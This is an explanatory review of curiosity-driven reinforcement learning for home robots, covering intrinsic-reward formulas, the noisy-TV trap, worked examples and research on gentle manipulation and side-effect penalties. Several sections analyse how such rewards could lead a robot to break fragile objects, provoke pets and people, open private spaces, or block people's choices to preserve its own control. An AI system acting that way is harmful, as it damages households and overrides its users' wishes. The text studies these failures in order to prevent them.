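# Curiosity-driven exploration versus user safety and comfort in home robots

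## How a curious robot works and what a household asks of it

Curiosity-driven exploration trains robots and other learning machines by rewarding them for encountering something new to them, whether or not it helps with a task. Computer scientists have worked on the idea since the early 1990s, largely because a machine that only repeats what already works tends to stop improving. Much of that work took place in video games and simulators, where a failed experiment does almost no harm. In a home, the robot experiments around people and their belongings, and some of those people never agreed to it.

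The method is a branch of reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a numerical score. At any moment the robot is in some *state*, which includes where it stands, what its cameras show, and what its gripper holds. It takes an *action*, such as pulling a handle. The robot then enters a new state and receives a *reward*, a number that its designers set high for results they want. A *policy* is the rule that picks an action for each state, and training adjusts the policy to make the total reward as large as possible. Designers usually discount later rewards, multiplying them by a factor slightly below 1 for every step of delay.

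A robot sent to fetch the cinnamon earns nothing until it has the cinnamon. If it starts out moving more or less at random, it may never succeed once, and then it has nothing to learn from. Random moves are enough in some environments, as Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, point out, but where rewards are rare they tend to leave the learner stuck with a poor policy. The usual remedy is to add a second reward:

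total reward = extrinsic reward + *w* × intrinsic reward

The extrinsic reward is for doing what the user or designer asked. The intrinsic reward is one the robot computes for itself, for example for novelty or learning, independent of any task. The weight *w* sets how much the intrinsic reward counts relative to the extrinsic one, and designers often shrink it as training goes on. Caron and colleagues note that the same sum also describes a robot that maximises its task reward while meeting a minimum quota of exploration, in which case the weight determines how much the robot must explore. They also warn that if the intrinsic reward never fades, it can pull the finished policy away from the best way of doing the task.

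### Six kinds of intrinsic reward

The simplest signal counts visits. If *N* is the number of times the robot has taken action *a* in state *s*, then

intrinsic reward = 1 / √*N*(*s*, *a*)

The bonus is 1 on the first try, a half on the fourth and a tenth on the hundredth. Some versions use 1/*N*, where *N* is the number of tries, so the bonus falls faster. A camera almost never captures the same image twice, so on a real robot a literal count of each view would stay at one. Designers instead use a pseudo-count, an estimate of how familiar the current view is.

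Prediction-error curiosity pays the robot for being wrong. The robot learns a model *f* that predicts the next state, and the reward is the distance between the prediction and the state *s′* that in fact follows:

intrinsic reward = ½ ‖*f*(*s*, *a*) − *s′*‖

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewards based on prediction error in 1991. The best-known modern version is the Intrinsic Curiosity Module, which Deepak Pathak and colleagues built for deep neural networks in 2017. The weakness of these rewards is that prediction errors can have two causes. Some come from reducible uncertainty, which more data would remove, such as what is inside a drawer the robot has never opened. Others come from irreducible uncertainty, randomness that no amount of data removes, such as exactly how clothes tumble in a dryer. Both kinds of error produce a reward, so a robot can keep watching the dryer long after it has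 nothing left to learn from it.

Ensemble disagreement was a later answer from Pathak's group, in 2019. The robot trains several models on its experience and collects a reward when their predictions differ:

intrinsic reward = average over *k* of ‖*f*ₖ(*s*, *a*) − mean prediction‖²

With enough data the models converge on the same average forecast even for a random process, and the payment dries up. Information gain aims at the same thing more directly. Write θ for the unknown settings of the robot's world model and *H* for entropy, a measure of how spread out its beliefs about those settings are. Then

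intrinsic reward = *H*(θ before the observation) − *H*(θ after it)

Caron and colleagues proved that bonuses of this kind converge to zero once the learner is certain enough about how its environment works. Their proof applies to the exact bonus, which a working robot has to approximate.

Learning progress is an intrinsic reward for the rate at which predictions improve, whatever the size of the error. If *E* is the average prediction error over a stretch of recent attempts, then

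intrinsic reward = *E*(earlier) − *E*(now)

The robot is rewarded only for activities at which it is currently getting better. It gets no reward from a drawer it has mastered, where its prediction error stays low, or from the dryer, where its error stays high. Schmidhuber's early papers contain the idea, and Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan built it into robots in the 2000s, in work modelled on how infants play.

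Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, rewards control. It measures how much the robot's choice of action tells an observer about what happens next, a quantity that information theory calls mutual information:

intrinsic reward = *I*(*a* ; *s′* | *s*)

A robot in the middle of a room with a free gripper can bring about many different outcomes, while one wedged behind the sofa gets nearly the same result whatever it tries.

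The choice among these signals makes a large difference to behaviour. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated fruit fly with 20 intrinsic-reward algorithms and no other reward. They kept the body, network and training budget the same, so only the reward signal differed. Some flies never turned, or turned in one direction only. The algorithm that came closest to real flies, in both behaviour and internal activity, was a relative of empowerment that learns a set of distinguishable skills. A simulated fly on a ball is very different from a robot in a kitchen, and an algorithm's resemblance to a real fly does not show that it is safe.

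### Eight cupboards

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for fetching an item, and it passes eight cupboards that it has never opened. Opening a cupboard adds 1 in weighted intrinsic reward the first time and carries an effort penalty of 0.5.

Without discounting, each detour adds 0.5 and takes nothing away from the 10, so the robot opens all eight cupboards and finishes with 14. Raising the reward for the errand to 1,000 makes no difference, because the robot collects it either way. The formula has no penalty for making someone wait, so the person waiting for the cinnamon may well conclude, wrongly, that the robot ranks cupboards above errands.

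If each detour now shrinks the task reward by a tenth, opening the first cupboard before delivery gains a net 0.5 but loses 1.0 in task reward, so the robot fetches the item first. After delivery there is no task reward left to shrink, so each cupboard is again worth a net 0.5, and the robot goes back and opens all eight. Discounting changes the order of events but not the amount of exploration.

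The value of the errand matters only if delivery ends the session. In that case, making eight detours first would reduce the errand's value from 10 to 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.3, and add 4 from the cupboards. The total of about 8.3 is less than 10, so the robot delivers the item and stops. For an errand worth 6, the total is about 6.6, so the robot explores the cupboards first.

The counting formula makes this slightly worse. A second look into the same cupboard earns a reward of 0.71 and a third earns 0.58, both above the effort penalty. The fourth earns 0.5, which only equals the penalty. So the robot has reason to open every cupboard three times, 24 openings in all. The designer can prevent this by cutting the weight below a half, but then the robot opens no cupboards and learns nothing about them. No weight makes the robot open the saucepan cupboard and leave the medicine cupboard shut,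 because the formula gives a reward of 1 for either.

### Three requirements

A household mainly wants such a robot not to break anything, intrude or unsettle anyone. "Household" here means everyone in the home, including children, guests and others who did not buy the robot.

Breakage includes injury, which is more serious than damage to objects. Engineers have made progress on hardware. The hands of NEO, 1X's humanoid home robot, have touch sensing and force control, though Vargas (2026) cautions in *Home robots can already walk* that a robot with good hands still needs reliable autonomy to handle everyday chores. The Chinese firm GigaAI says that sensors in its SeeLight S1 will stop the robot the instant it touches a child or a pet, according to Fast Company's *China is deploying the first home cleaning humanoid robot butlers*. Stopping on contact can limit an injury, but it is too late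 to save a glass that the robot has already knocked over.

Avoiding intrusion is harder to reconcile with curiosity. *居家机器人，何时进家门？* (龚, 2026), a report from a technology fair in Wuzhen, includes an interview with Liu Shaoshan, who heads a centre for embodied intelligence in Shenzhen. He says that, to protect privacy, home robots should process images on board wherever possible and collect only what the task needs. The second rule conflicts almost by definition with an intrinsic reward, which encourages the robot to seek information that no task requires. An owner can put some rooms off limits, as 1X allows with NEO, but the permitted rooms may also contain private things, such as letters in a kitchen drawer.

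Unsettling people is the vaguest of the three. A robot that stands in front of an open wardrobe at three in the morning may have damaged nothing and recorded nothing, but the person who finds it there still has a fair complaint. Liu lists intelligence, reliable safety, cost and social trust as the four main obstacles to home robots, and trust is the one that has no obvious sensor to measure it.

None of the three requirements appears in the reward formula. Designers have to write them in, or impose them from outside.

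### Home robots in late 2026

The robots that would have to meet these requirements are still poor at housework. In *Where Autonomy Works* (February 2026), Rivière and Denain graded six household chores on a five-step scale from early research to production deployment. Only laundry folding and bedroom tidying reached the middle grade, "validated in lab". Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants and taking out the trash were one step lower, and cooking was at the bottom. Robots were typically two to ten times slower than people, which Rivière and Denain think matters little if the owner is out.

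Newer figures show some progress. Figure, a California maker of humanoids, reported in September that its robots completed 56% of trials in 30 homes they had never been in. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and only finished tasks counted, according to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*. Figure assessed its own robots, however. *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* (Ticong, 2026) reported in April that robots did much worse in Stanford's AI Index, failing roughly 88% of household tasks. The two results come from different tests and do not contradict each other. By either result, robots that can do the chores unsupervised are some way off.

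1X takes orders for NEO at $20,000, or $499 a month, and planned its first US deliveries for 2026. The robot does only basic chores on its own, and 1X will not let it cook at first. For unfamiliar tasks, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot remotely with a virtual-reality headset. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* describes an early press trial in which NEO, under human control the whole time, took more than a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. GigaAI announced a pilot of 100 robots in its own employees' homes. At the Wuzhen fair, 龚 watched two robots spread a quilt together, each pausing when the other lost its grip, and saw a robot dog fail to demonstrate its object-finding because of the crowd. One founder at the fair argued that robots should enter homes last, after they have matured in hotels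 and serviced apartments.

Almost all of these machines learn from people. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a well-known set of test tasks for humanoids explains that someone operates the robot remotely through a task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026) explains that some of the most impressive public demonstrations also use this remote control, called teleoperation. A video of a robot pouring drinks may therefore mostly show what the person holding the controls can do.

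Companies now give robots broad training as a base for the demonstrations. Figure collects videos of everyday human activity through a phone app, and *Introducing Index* claims more than 44,000 contributors a week. Without that dataset, the 56% completion rate in unfamiliar homes fell to 9%. Some training also happens in simulation. *Introducing Helix 02* reports that one component of an earlier Figure system learned entirely this way, across more than 200,000 parallel environments. Companies also use data from robots already in use. 1X, for example, uses its remote sessions to improve the model that NEO runs on. This is a form of fleet learning, in which a company trains one shared model on data from many robots and sends the update back to all of them.

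No consumer home robot is publicly known to run an open-ended curiosity reward, though a manufacturer could be using an intrinsic reward without announcing it. The companies describe using demonstrations, remote operation, human video and simulation. Research robots have come closer. In his doctoral thesis, *Autonomous Embodied Agents*, Bigazzi (2023) used a curiosity reward to train agents to explore indoor spaces. The training took place in virtual buildings, where the agents could not break anything. He also ran models trained in simulation on a low-cost wheeled robot in real rooms, where they performed worse than in the simulator. A more loosely related example is OpenAI's model Astra, which can teach itself to paint a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robotic arm, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. The model works out for itself how to reach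 a goal that a person has set.

For now, the conflict between curiosity and comfort is mostly about robots that companies might build. Companies have a reason to try, because robots are currently trained on demonstrations, which cover only the situations somebody thought to include. Rivière and Denain call generalisation to new objects and arrangements the key bottleneck for household robots, because no owner wants to retrain a machine after buying a different duvet. Liu similarly argues that nobody can train a separate system for every household. A robot capable of self-directed practice, meaning trials that it chooses in order to learn and that no one asked for, could in principle work out how to handle a sticky drawer or an odd-shaped kettle on its own. Whether it should do so in an occupied home is disputed.

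There are five main views on how to reconcile a home robot's curiosity with the household's safety and comfort. The first is that designers should change the curiosity signal so that the robot is rewarded for learning something and stops exploring once there is nothing left to learn. The second is to keep the signal but add constraints, which are limits the robot must respect both during and after learning, whatever reward it would gain by breaking them. Engineers call this safe exploration. The third is to add a permission gate, a rule that certain trials may start only after a person has agreed. This protects the household, but somebody has to answer the robot's questions. The fourth is to let the robot practise freely, but only when the home is empty, inside a marked zone, or in a digital twin, a simulated copy of that home. The fifth is that robots should not explore in homes at all,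 but should arrive already trained and improve through fleet learning, with any experiments done elsewhere.

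## Why breakable things, people and pets attract a curious robot

The things a curious robot seeks out depend on the reward signal its designers chose and on what in the home still produces reward after the first few days. Walls, shelves and sofas soon stop producing any. People, pets and breakable objects continue to, because people and pets keep doing new things and because, after breaking one object, the robot can break another.

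### The noisy television

The attraction is easiest to see when a robot is rewarded for prediction error. A bookshelf stops producing reward once the robot can predict what it will see there. A toddler on the rug, like clothes tumbling in a dryer, can keep producing reward because even after a month of watching, the robot may still be unable to predict which way the child will turn.

Researchers call this the noisy TV problem, after a thought experiment about a television that shows random pictures. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their learner started in the room furthest from the goal in a simulated nine-room maze. When the only reward was at the goal, it never got there. With a prediction-error reward added, it typically learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then put a television in the maze and gave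 the learner an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although in long runs the learner sometimes ended up reaching the goal consistently.

Designers can partly protect a robot from noise by having it predict only those features of a scene that its own actions affect. The robot then ignores rustling leaves, or a television that somebody else is watching. Burda and colleagues tested a learner with this protection, but a television still slowed it when it could change the channel, because the noise was then an effect of its own actions. A dog is more like this television than like the leaves, since it reacts when the robot moves.

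The noise doesn't have to be truly random, either. Burda and colleagues point out that a weak model or a partial view of the scene can cause the same problem. If a dog runs to the door because it has heard the postman, its behavior looks random to a robot without a microphone.

### The arithmetic of a dog

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, use a standard result that splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

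expected squared error = noise + bias² + variance

Prediction error combines noise, bias and variance. Noise is irreducible uncertainty. Bias remains because the model is the wrong kind to capture the pattern. Variance comes from having seen too little data, and more data removes it. A curious robot should go where variance is high, but it can observe only the total error.

Suppose a robot predicts how far a dog will move along the hall in the next second. The dog's moves vary at random around a fixed average, with a standard deviation of half a metre, so the noise is 0.25 (in square metres). The robot forecasts the average of the moves it has seen so far, which makes the bias zero. After *n* sightings,

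expected squared error = 0.25 × (1 + 1/*n*)

The noise stays at 0.25, while the variance, 0.25/*n*, shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. If the robot trains several models, each on its own *n* sightings, the ensemble-disagreement reward is the variance across their forecasts, which also averages 0.25/*n*. Learning progress is the fall in error from one sighting to the next.

| Sightings | Prediction error | Ensemble disagreement | Learning progress |
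|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | – |
| 2 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.275 | 0.025 | 0.0028 |
| 100 | 0.2525 | 0.0025 | 0.000025 |

Over 1,000 sightings, the prediction-error robot receives a total reward of about 252. The learning-progress robot can receive at most 0.25 in total after its first sighting, however long it watches, because each reward equals a drop in its prediction error, and that error cannot fall below the noise.

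Suppose an unopened drawer is worth 4 in prediction error and takes 20 seconds to reach and open, which works out to 0.2 per second. The dog, at one sighting a second, is worth at least 0.25 per second, so the robot stays with the dog instead of opening the drawer.

Mavor-Parker and colleagues ran a test much like this with pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 was always followed by the same picture, and a 1 by a random digit from 2 to 9. An ordinary predictor never reduced its error on the random pairs, so a learner rewarded for prediction error would have kept returning to them. A second network estimated how noisy each outcome would be, and when the researchers subtracted that estimate from the reward, the two kinds of pair became equally rewarding. In simulated grid worlds of four and six rooms, only the learner that used this subtraction explored much of the space when a noisy television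 was present.

The example oversimplifies the dog. Real dogs have habits, and whether a habit counts as noise depends partly on the robot. The dog's run to the door is reducible uncertainty for a robot with a microphone but noise for one without, and a well-designed reward should not encourage a robot to study noise. A robot with better sensors and a more capable model may therefore find more to learn from a pet.

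### People are partly learnable

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, tested how different rewards divide a learner's attention between living things and noise. The learner sat in the middle of a simulated room and could only stay still or turn left or right by one of four angles. Each quarter of the room held some objects, and plain spheres there acted out one kind of behaviour. The learner could see only one behaviour at a time. Some spheres stood still, moved back and forth, or wandered at random. Others imitated animate behaviour by approaching objects one after another, chasing, copying a partner, or playing peekaboo. Each animate behaviour had a predictable version and a more random one, making eight in all.

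Kim and colleagues' own reward is a form of learning progress, measured by how much better the learner's current model predicts than a slowly updated average of its past models. They compared it with an older version of learning progress that looks back only one update, with prediction error, with disagreement among three models, and with random network distillation. In random network distillation, the learner is trained to match the output of a fixed random network, and it does badly on anything unfamiliar.

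The table gives each learner's final accuracy as a multiple of the accuracy from turning at random. The mixed room held one behaviour of each type, and the noisy room held three random wanderers and one animate behaviour. The last column counts the cases in which the learner looked at the animate spheres in the noisy room much less than a random learner did.

| Reward | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixated on noise |
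|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' learning progress | 7.83 | 13.79 | 0 of 8 |
| Older learning progress | 2.2 | 2.46 | 0 of 8 |
| Random network distillation | 1.25 | 0.85 | 4 of 8 |
| Ensemble disagreement | 0.62 | 0.76 | 7 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 | 0.59 | 8 of 8 |

In the dog calculation, ensemble disagreement fades quickly, but this assumes ideal models that settle on the same average. Kim and colleagues' three models never did so for the wandering spheres, and memory limits made a larger ensemble impractical. An ensemble on a real robot may therefore keep watching noise that it would ignore in theory. The plotted performance figures come from the best five of ten runs, so typical performance may be worse, though the gaps between methods are large.

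With the new progress reward, the learner turned to the animate spheres early on for every animate behaviour in the attention analysis. It did so because they were the hardest things in the room that it could still learn, not because anyone had programmed it to favour them. In a small pilot study, twelve adults wearing eye trackers showed a similar pattern when they watched ball-shaped robots, although Kim and colleagues call the pilot too limited for firm conclusions.

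The learner lost interest in the animate spheres once it could predict them. In a home, that may take much longer. The spheres followed fixed programs, but a toddler who could only crawl in March may be opening doors by June, and a two-year-old plays peekaboo differently from a baby. Each such change makes the robot's model wrong again, and the robot makes learning progress by catching up. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes the same weakness with televisions. A signal that ignores a screen flipping between a few preset pictures can still trap a learner forever in front of one that keeps showing new pictures, which is closer to how people behave.

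People and pets also respond to what a robot does. Kim and colleagues' peekaboo sphere hid when the learner looked at it, but the learner could only look. A robot with wheels and arms could produce its own data by provoking reactions. If it rolls towards a cat, the cat may jump onto the table. After a few repetitions, the robot can predict the jump and gets less reward for it. But the cat also learns, and may start leaving the room when it hears the motors, which gives the robot something else to learn.

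Burda and colleagues saw a harmless form of this in the video game Pong, where curiosity-driven agents controlled both paddles. Neither agent was rewarded for long rallies, yet the rallies kept getting longer until they broke the program that ran the game. We can only guess whether a robot and a bored child would settle into a similar exchange, but nothing in the robot's reward would prevent it.

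Empowerment, which rewards control, also attracts a robot to pets and people, but for a different reason. Imagine a robot that can make four sounds. If the dog reacts differently to each, the robot's choice of sound determines one of four outcomes, which gives it 2 bits of empowerment. If the dog ignores all four sounds, or reacts at random, the choice gives it none. A well-trained dog would therefore be valuable to this robot, as would a parent who always comes running at the sound of a dropped pan, while a noisy television would not, because the robot can't control the noise.

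### A robot among strangers

In *Intrinsically motivated reinforcement learning for human-robot interaction in the real-world*, Qureshi, Nakamura and colleagues (2018) used 13,938 interactions between people and Pepper, a commercial humanoid robot. Pepper recorded them over 14 days, for about four hours a day, in public places such as a cafeteria, common rooms and a department reception. It could wait, look at someone, wave or offer its hand. The researchers trained one network on these interactions to predict whether a handshake, eye contact or a smile would follow each action. A second network learned to choose the actions. Its reward was 1 when all three predictions were right, -0.1 when all three were wrong, and 0 otherwise.

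This reward is intrinsic, but it is nearly the reverse of prediction-error curiosity, because Pepper received the most reward for actions whose consequences it could foresee. It learned to wait when people were walking away or talking to each other, to wave at people in the distance, and to offer its hand to someone who stood in front of it and looked at it.

On 560 new interactions, the predictor got all three events right 88.9% of the time. The researchers then ran lunchtime sessions of 600 actions each. The trained robot collected a total reward of 66, compared with 17 for one that acted at random. Its offered handshakes succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 17% for the random robot and 48% for a version that the researchers had rewarded directly for handshakes. Each figure comes from a single day, so the gap between 51% and 48% could easily be chance, though the larger gaps between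 the trained and random robots are less likely to be.

When Qureshi and colleagues raised the penalty for wrong predictions, the robot mostly waited. Waving and offering a hand are the two actions most likely to change what a person is doing, which makes the result harder to predict. If the robot were instead rewarded for prediction errors, the actions that disrupt people most would tend to earn the most reward. The researchers did not test that version, so this is an inference from their design, but their penalty experiment supports it.

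Pepper also had no memory of whom it had already greeted. If a person stayed put after a handshake, it offered its hand again, and within seconds people stopped responding. People in the cafeteria could also walk away. That is harder for people who live with a robot, and how much repetition they would tolerate is a separate question.

### Things that break once

Unlike a dog, a glass can give the robot a large reward only once, because the robot can't restore it after breaking it. If the robot's model expects a pushed glass to keep sliding, the fall from the counter produces a large error and so a large reward. The fragments then lie still, and the error on them fades as it did for the bookshelf.

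But a home may hold dozens of other glasses, plates and ornaments. After a few breakages, a good model predicts that the next glass will shatter too, but hardly any model will predict where each fragment lands, so prediction error keeps rewarding breakage. Ensemble disagreement should fade. If it fades as fast as in the dog example, it will be a tenth as large after ten broken glasses as after one. A visit count that treats every object as new gives the full bonus for each.

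Burda and colleagues studied another kind of irreversible event, the death of a character in a video game. They removed the signal that tells the learner a game has ended, so that death became "just another transition to the agent, to be avoided only if it is boring". Their learners still avoided dying, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they could already predict well. In Breakout, where a ball knocks bricks out of a wall, the learner's score rose without any reward for scoring. Each brick removed left a more complicated pattern, while running out of lives restored the familiar, complete wall.

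A curious learner in that game has a reason to break bricks and a reason to stay alive. In a home, a curious robot has only the reason to break things, because when a vase falls, nothing resets and the robot sees a new scene.

A robot that plans ahead might still spare the vase, because an intact vase allows more experiments. Suppose that handling it gently brings a reward of 0.5 a day, smashing it brings a single reward of 3, and the robot discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per day. Gentle handling is then worth 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5, so the robot leaves the vase intact. But the reward for gentle handling falls as the vase becomes familiar. Once it reaches 0.2 a day, gentle handling is worth only 2, and the robot smashes the vase. On these numbers, the vase is in most danger after the robot has learned everything else about it. Closed bedrooms would also attract the robot, because it has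 learned little about what is inside.

### Two toy kitchens

*ALAN* (Mendonca, Bahl and Pathak, 2023) used rewards of this kind on a real robot arm in two play kitchens, each about a metre across, with no task to do. One part of the reward was for visible change, which software measured by masking the arm out of the camera image and calculating how much of the rest differed from the image at the start of the attempt. The other part was for how much several models' predictions of what would change next differed from each other.

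The researchers studied six objects separately: a cabinet, a knife and a hanging pan in one kitchen, and a shelf, a fridge and a pot in the other. The arm made about 100 to 150 attempts per object, each 20 steps long. The total, roughly 600 to 900 attempts, is small for a robot learning from camera images. An object detector helped by placing the gripper near the object at the start.

Afterwards the researchers showed the system photographs of goals, such as an open fridge, and gave it ten tries at each. It opened the cabinet every time, the shelf eight times and the fridge seven times, and it picked up the knife six times. LEXA, an earlier exploration method, opened the cabinet twice and failed every try at the other three tasks. Much of LEXA's learning had gone into predicting the arm, which filled a large part of the image. The arm never picked up the knife when the system was rewarded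 for change alone, so the curiosity component contributed to the new system's success.

These results are good evidence that a real arm can quickly learn useful skills from rewards that don't depend on what an owner wants. They also show how such a reward could go wrong in a home. The software compares each image with the first one, so a door that the arm opens counts as change in every later image until the arm closes it. Spilled flour would keep earning reward until the attempt ended. The reward for change also does not fade as the robot learns, because it depends on how the scene has changed and not on what the robot already knows.

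The mask also covers only the robot, so a cat walking through the picture would count as change. A robot that had learned to make the cat move could collect the reward at will. Mendonca and colleagues did not test this.

The experiment also does not give a rate of damage. The researchers did not report breakages, and they counted knocking over the pot as a success, which makes sense in a study of exploration. A person put the knife or the pan back when it fell, and stepped in when safety required it. In an ordinary kitchen, the residents would have to hang the pan back up themselves.

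Laboratory results like these can show which events a reward favours and how fast a robot learns from them, but not how often a robot would break things over a year or what it would learn to do to a particular family. Kim and colleagues' learner could only turn its gaze. Pepper met real people but had just four actions, and the toy kitchens had no residents.

Work since 2025 has not solved the problem of noise. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration near noisy televisions an open problem. It proposes another learning-progress reward, based on findings that people track their own progress as they explore. The 2026 fruit-fly comparison by Kutscher and colleagues included both ensemble disagreement and Kim and colleagues' progress reward, but the flies trained among obstacles and odour sources, so the comparison reveals little about how a learner behaves around people or pets.

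The proof by Caron and colleagues that information-gain bonuses fade to zero looks more reassuring for a household, but it assumes that the environment has one fixed set of rules, which the learner gradually discovers. This assumption is reasonable for drawers and kettles. When a baby learns to walk or a puppy grows up, some of the rules change, and the proof no longer guarantees that the robot's curiosity about them will end.

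## Changing what the robot is curious about

The first of the five views is that curiosity does harm only when its reward directs the robot to the wrong things, so designers should change the reward. Kutscher and colleagues' flies and Kim and colleagues' learner give this view some support, since both behaved very differently under a different reward. With a better reward, nobody in the household would have to supervise the robot or answer its questions. A better reward could also make the robot careful while it is still learning, when it is clumsiest.

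### Curiosity about impact

The best worked-out example is a robot hand. Huang, Zambelli and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Gentle Object Manipulation with Curiosity-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wanted the hand to learn without wrecking itself or the things it touched. Weaker motors were no answer, because some jobs, such as hammering a nail, need a moment of high force. They penalised sudden contact instead, which they measured as impact:

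impact = max(0, force at the next moment − force now)

Force is measured in newtons (N), and one newton is roughly the weight of a small apple. A hand that keeps pressing with a steady 20 N has an impact of zero, while one that goes from 0 to 20 N in a single step has an impact of 20.

Every useful touch involves some impact, so the penalty is lenient towards small ones:

penalty = impact × (1 − acceptability)

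acceptability = 1 / (1 + e^(2 × (impact − 2)))

With these settings, the penalty is about 0.12 for an impact of 1 N, 1 for 2 N, and almost 5 for 5 N. Suppose the hand gets a reward of 1 for pressing a block with 5.5 N. If it reaches that force in one jump, the penalty is about 5.5, far more than the reward. But the controller acts 20 times a second, so the hand could instead add 0.55 N at a time and reach the same force in half a second. The ten small penalties would then total about 0.29, well below the reward.

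With the penalty alone, however, the hand never found the slow press. It received penalties for clumsy contact long before its first success, and it ended up touching nothing.

To get it touching things again, Huang and colleagues rewarded the hand for mispredicting the penalty. Five small neural networks learned to forecast the penalty that would follow each action. Surprise was high when the networks had given the actual penalty a low probability. The penalty and the new reward together come to

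combined signal = *a* × surprise − (1 − *a*) × penalty

where *a* is close to 1 for small penalties and close to 0 for large ones. With the midpoint at 2, a penalty of 1 lets through 88% of the surprise, and a penalty of 4 lets through less than 2%. The hand therefore gains most from contacts that are light and still unfamiliar. It has no reason to find out exactly how bad a hard blow would be, only that it would be bad. If there is no penalty, there is no surprise reward either, so waving the fingers in the air earns nothing. The researchers took the idea partly from work on children's risky play, which some developmental psychologists think helps children learn their physical limits.

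### The block that breaks

Huang and colleagues first trained a robot hand in simulation with no task and only a block to touch. The hand had five fingers, 20 motors and touch sensors in its fingertips. When they rewarded it only for surprise about what would happen next, the largest impact in each attempt ranged from 5 to 15 N. Adding the impact penalty lowered the range to 0 to 5 N.

That drop occurred with both kinds of curiosity, but for different reasons. A hand with general curiosity and the penalty mostly explored odd finger positions and seldom touched the block, while a hand that was curious about the penalty touched the block more often and more gently. The researchers recorded impacts throughout training, so the figures cover the learning period as well as the finished skill. Impacts still ranged up to 5 N, which could break something delicate.

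In the next experiment, the hand received a reward of 1 for pressing the block with more than 5 N. With the task reward alone, it learned quickly but hit the block hard. With the penalty added, it didn't learn the task reliably, even when given general curiosity or Pathak's Intrinsic Curiosity Module. With curiosity about the penalty, it learned as fast as it had without the penalty and pressed the block gently.

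In the hardest version, the block broke if the impact ever exceeded 3 N. Breaking it ended the attempt and subtracted 0.5 from the reward, while a successful press still required more than 5 N and added 5. The hand could meet both conditions by increasing the force gradually. A fingertip that goes from 0 to 2, then 4, then 5.5 N ends above 5 N without any step larger than 2 N. With only the task reward, the hand broke the block a few times and then stopped touching it. The hand again learned fastest when it was curious about the penalty.

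The results carried over to a real robot hand pressing a foam block, over 25,000 training steps and three runs per method. Curiosity about the penalty was the most consistent method on the fragile task. Hands with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module sometimes struck the block with more than 5 N and never reliably learned to press it. The block had a force sensor attached, and a software rule determined when it counted as broken. This is a sensible way to run the experiment, but it doesn't measure how often the hand would break real dishes. The curiosity reward started only after 8,000 steps, roughly a third of the run, to give the prediction networks time to improve.

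*Tactile Curiosity Drives Robot Interaction* (2026) rewards a robot for uncertainty about what it will feel. In simulation, the robot learned to grasp objects with no task reward. The curiosity reward draws the robot to contact, which helps it learn but does little to ensure that the contact is gentle. *Gentle Manipulation Policy Learning via Demonstrations from VLM Planned Atomic Skills* (2025) uses force penalties to train individual skills, including the horizontal pull that opens a drawer.

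*ContactExplorer* (2026) also raises a technical objection, that Huang and colleagues' measure is too coarse because it covers the hand as a whole and ignores which finger touches which part of an object. It warns too that force readings fluctuate sharply as contact begins and ends, and it rewards new patterns of contact instead. *PlayPolicy* (2026) goes further and learns from human play, arguing that curiosity signals do not steer a robot towards safe contact with objects. That criticism seems fair for prediction error and random network distillation, the signals it names. It seems less fair for a reward built around light contact, although the evidence for that reward is limited to one hand and one block.

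### Competence as a counterweight

Another way to redirect curiosity is to pair it with empowerment, the reward for control. *From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested this in a grid world with fatal lava and slippery ice. The agent started in a corner and had to pass through a gap between walls and lava before it could see the rest of the map. From there it could reach a large open area by a short route over the ice or a longer one on firm ground.

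An agent rewarded for information gain discovered the most over 10,000 steps, but it died often because it kept returning to the ice to predict its slides, and slid into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment never left its starting position and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two explored most of the map and avoided uncontrollable places once it had recognised them. It was among the best of the agents compared at finding new places without dying.

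Information gain is supposed to ignore pure randomness, so in theory it should not have drawn the agent to ice. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that in practice it often fails to separate reducible from irreducible uncertainty. They saw the same problem when they replaced the simple agent with one that had to build its own world model from images. That agent fixated on walls that moved at random. Combining the rewards still helped it, but less clearly. This matters for home robots because they would also have to learn from images.

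The larger difficulty is that empowerment gives a robot little reason to protect the user's belongings. An agent that values control has good reason to avoid lava, which would kill it, but breaking a vase leaves the robot in working order. Suppose a robot can pick up any one of 16 objects and do nothing else. Its empowerment is log₂ 16, or 4 bits. If it smashes one object, its empowerment falls only to log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, whether the object was a jam jar or a wedding present.

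*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a second problem. An agent that maximises empowerment should avoid irreversible changes, but it also has a reason to stop people from making them. The paper gives the example of a sushi restaurant, where an agent might take a dish off the conveyor belt so that a hungry customer cannot eat it. A kitchen robot could have the same reason to hide the last biscuits.

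### Penalties for side effects

A designer who cares about the vase can put it, or something that stands for it, into the reward. Krakovna and colleagues wanted to do this without listing every object in advance. They subtract a penalty for changing the surroundings:

total reward = task reward − β × deviation

The weight β sets how much the penalty counts. Their measure of deviation, called relative reachability, asks how many situations the robot can no longer bring about:

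deviation = average over all states of max(0, reachability from the baseline − reachability from the current state)

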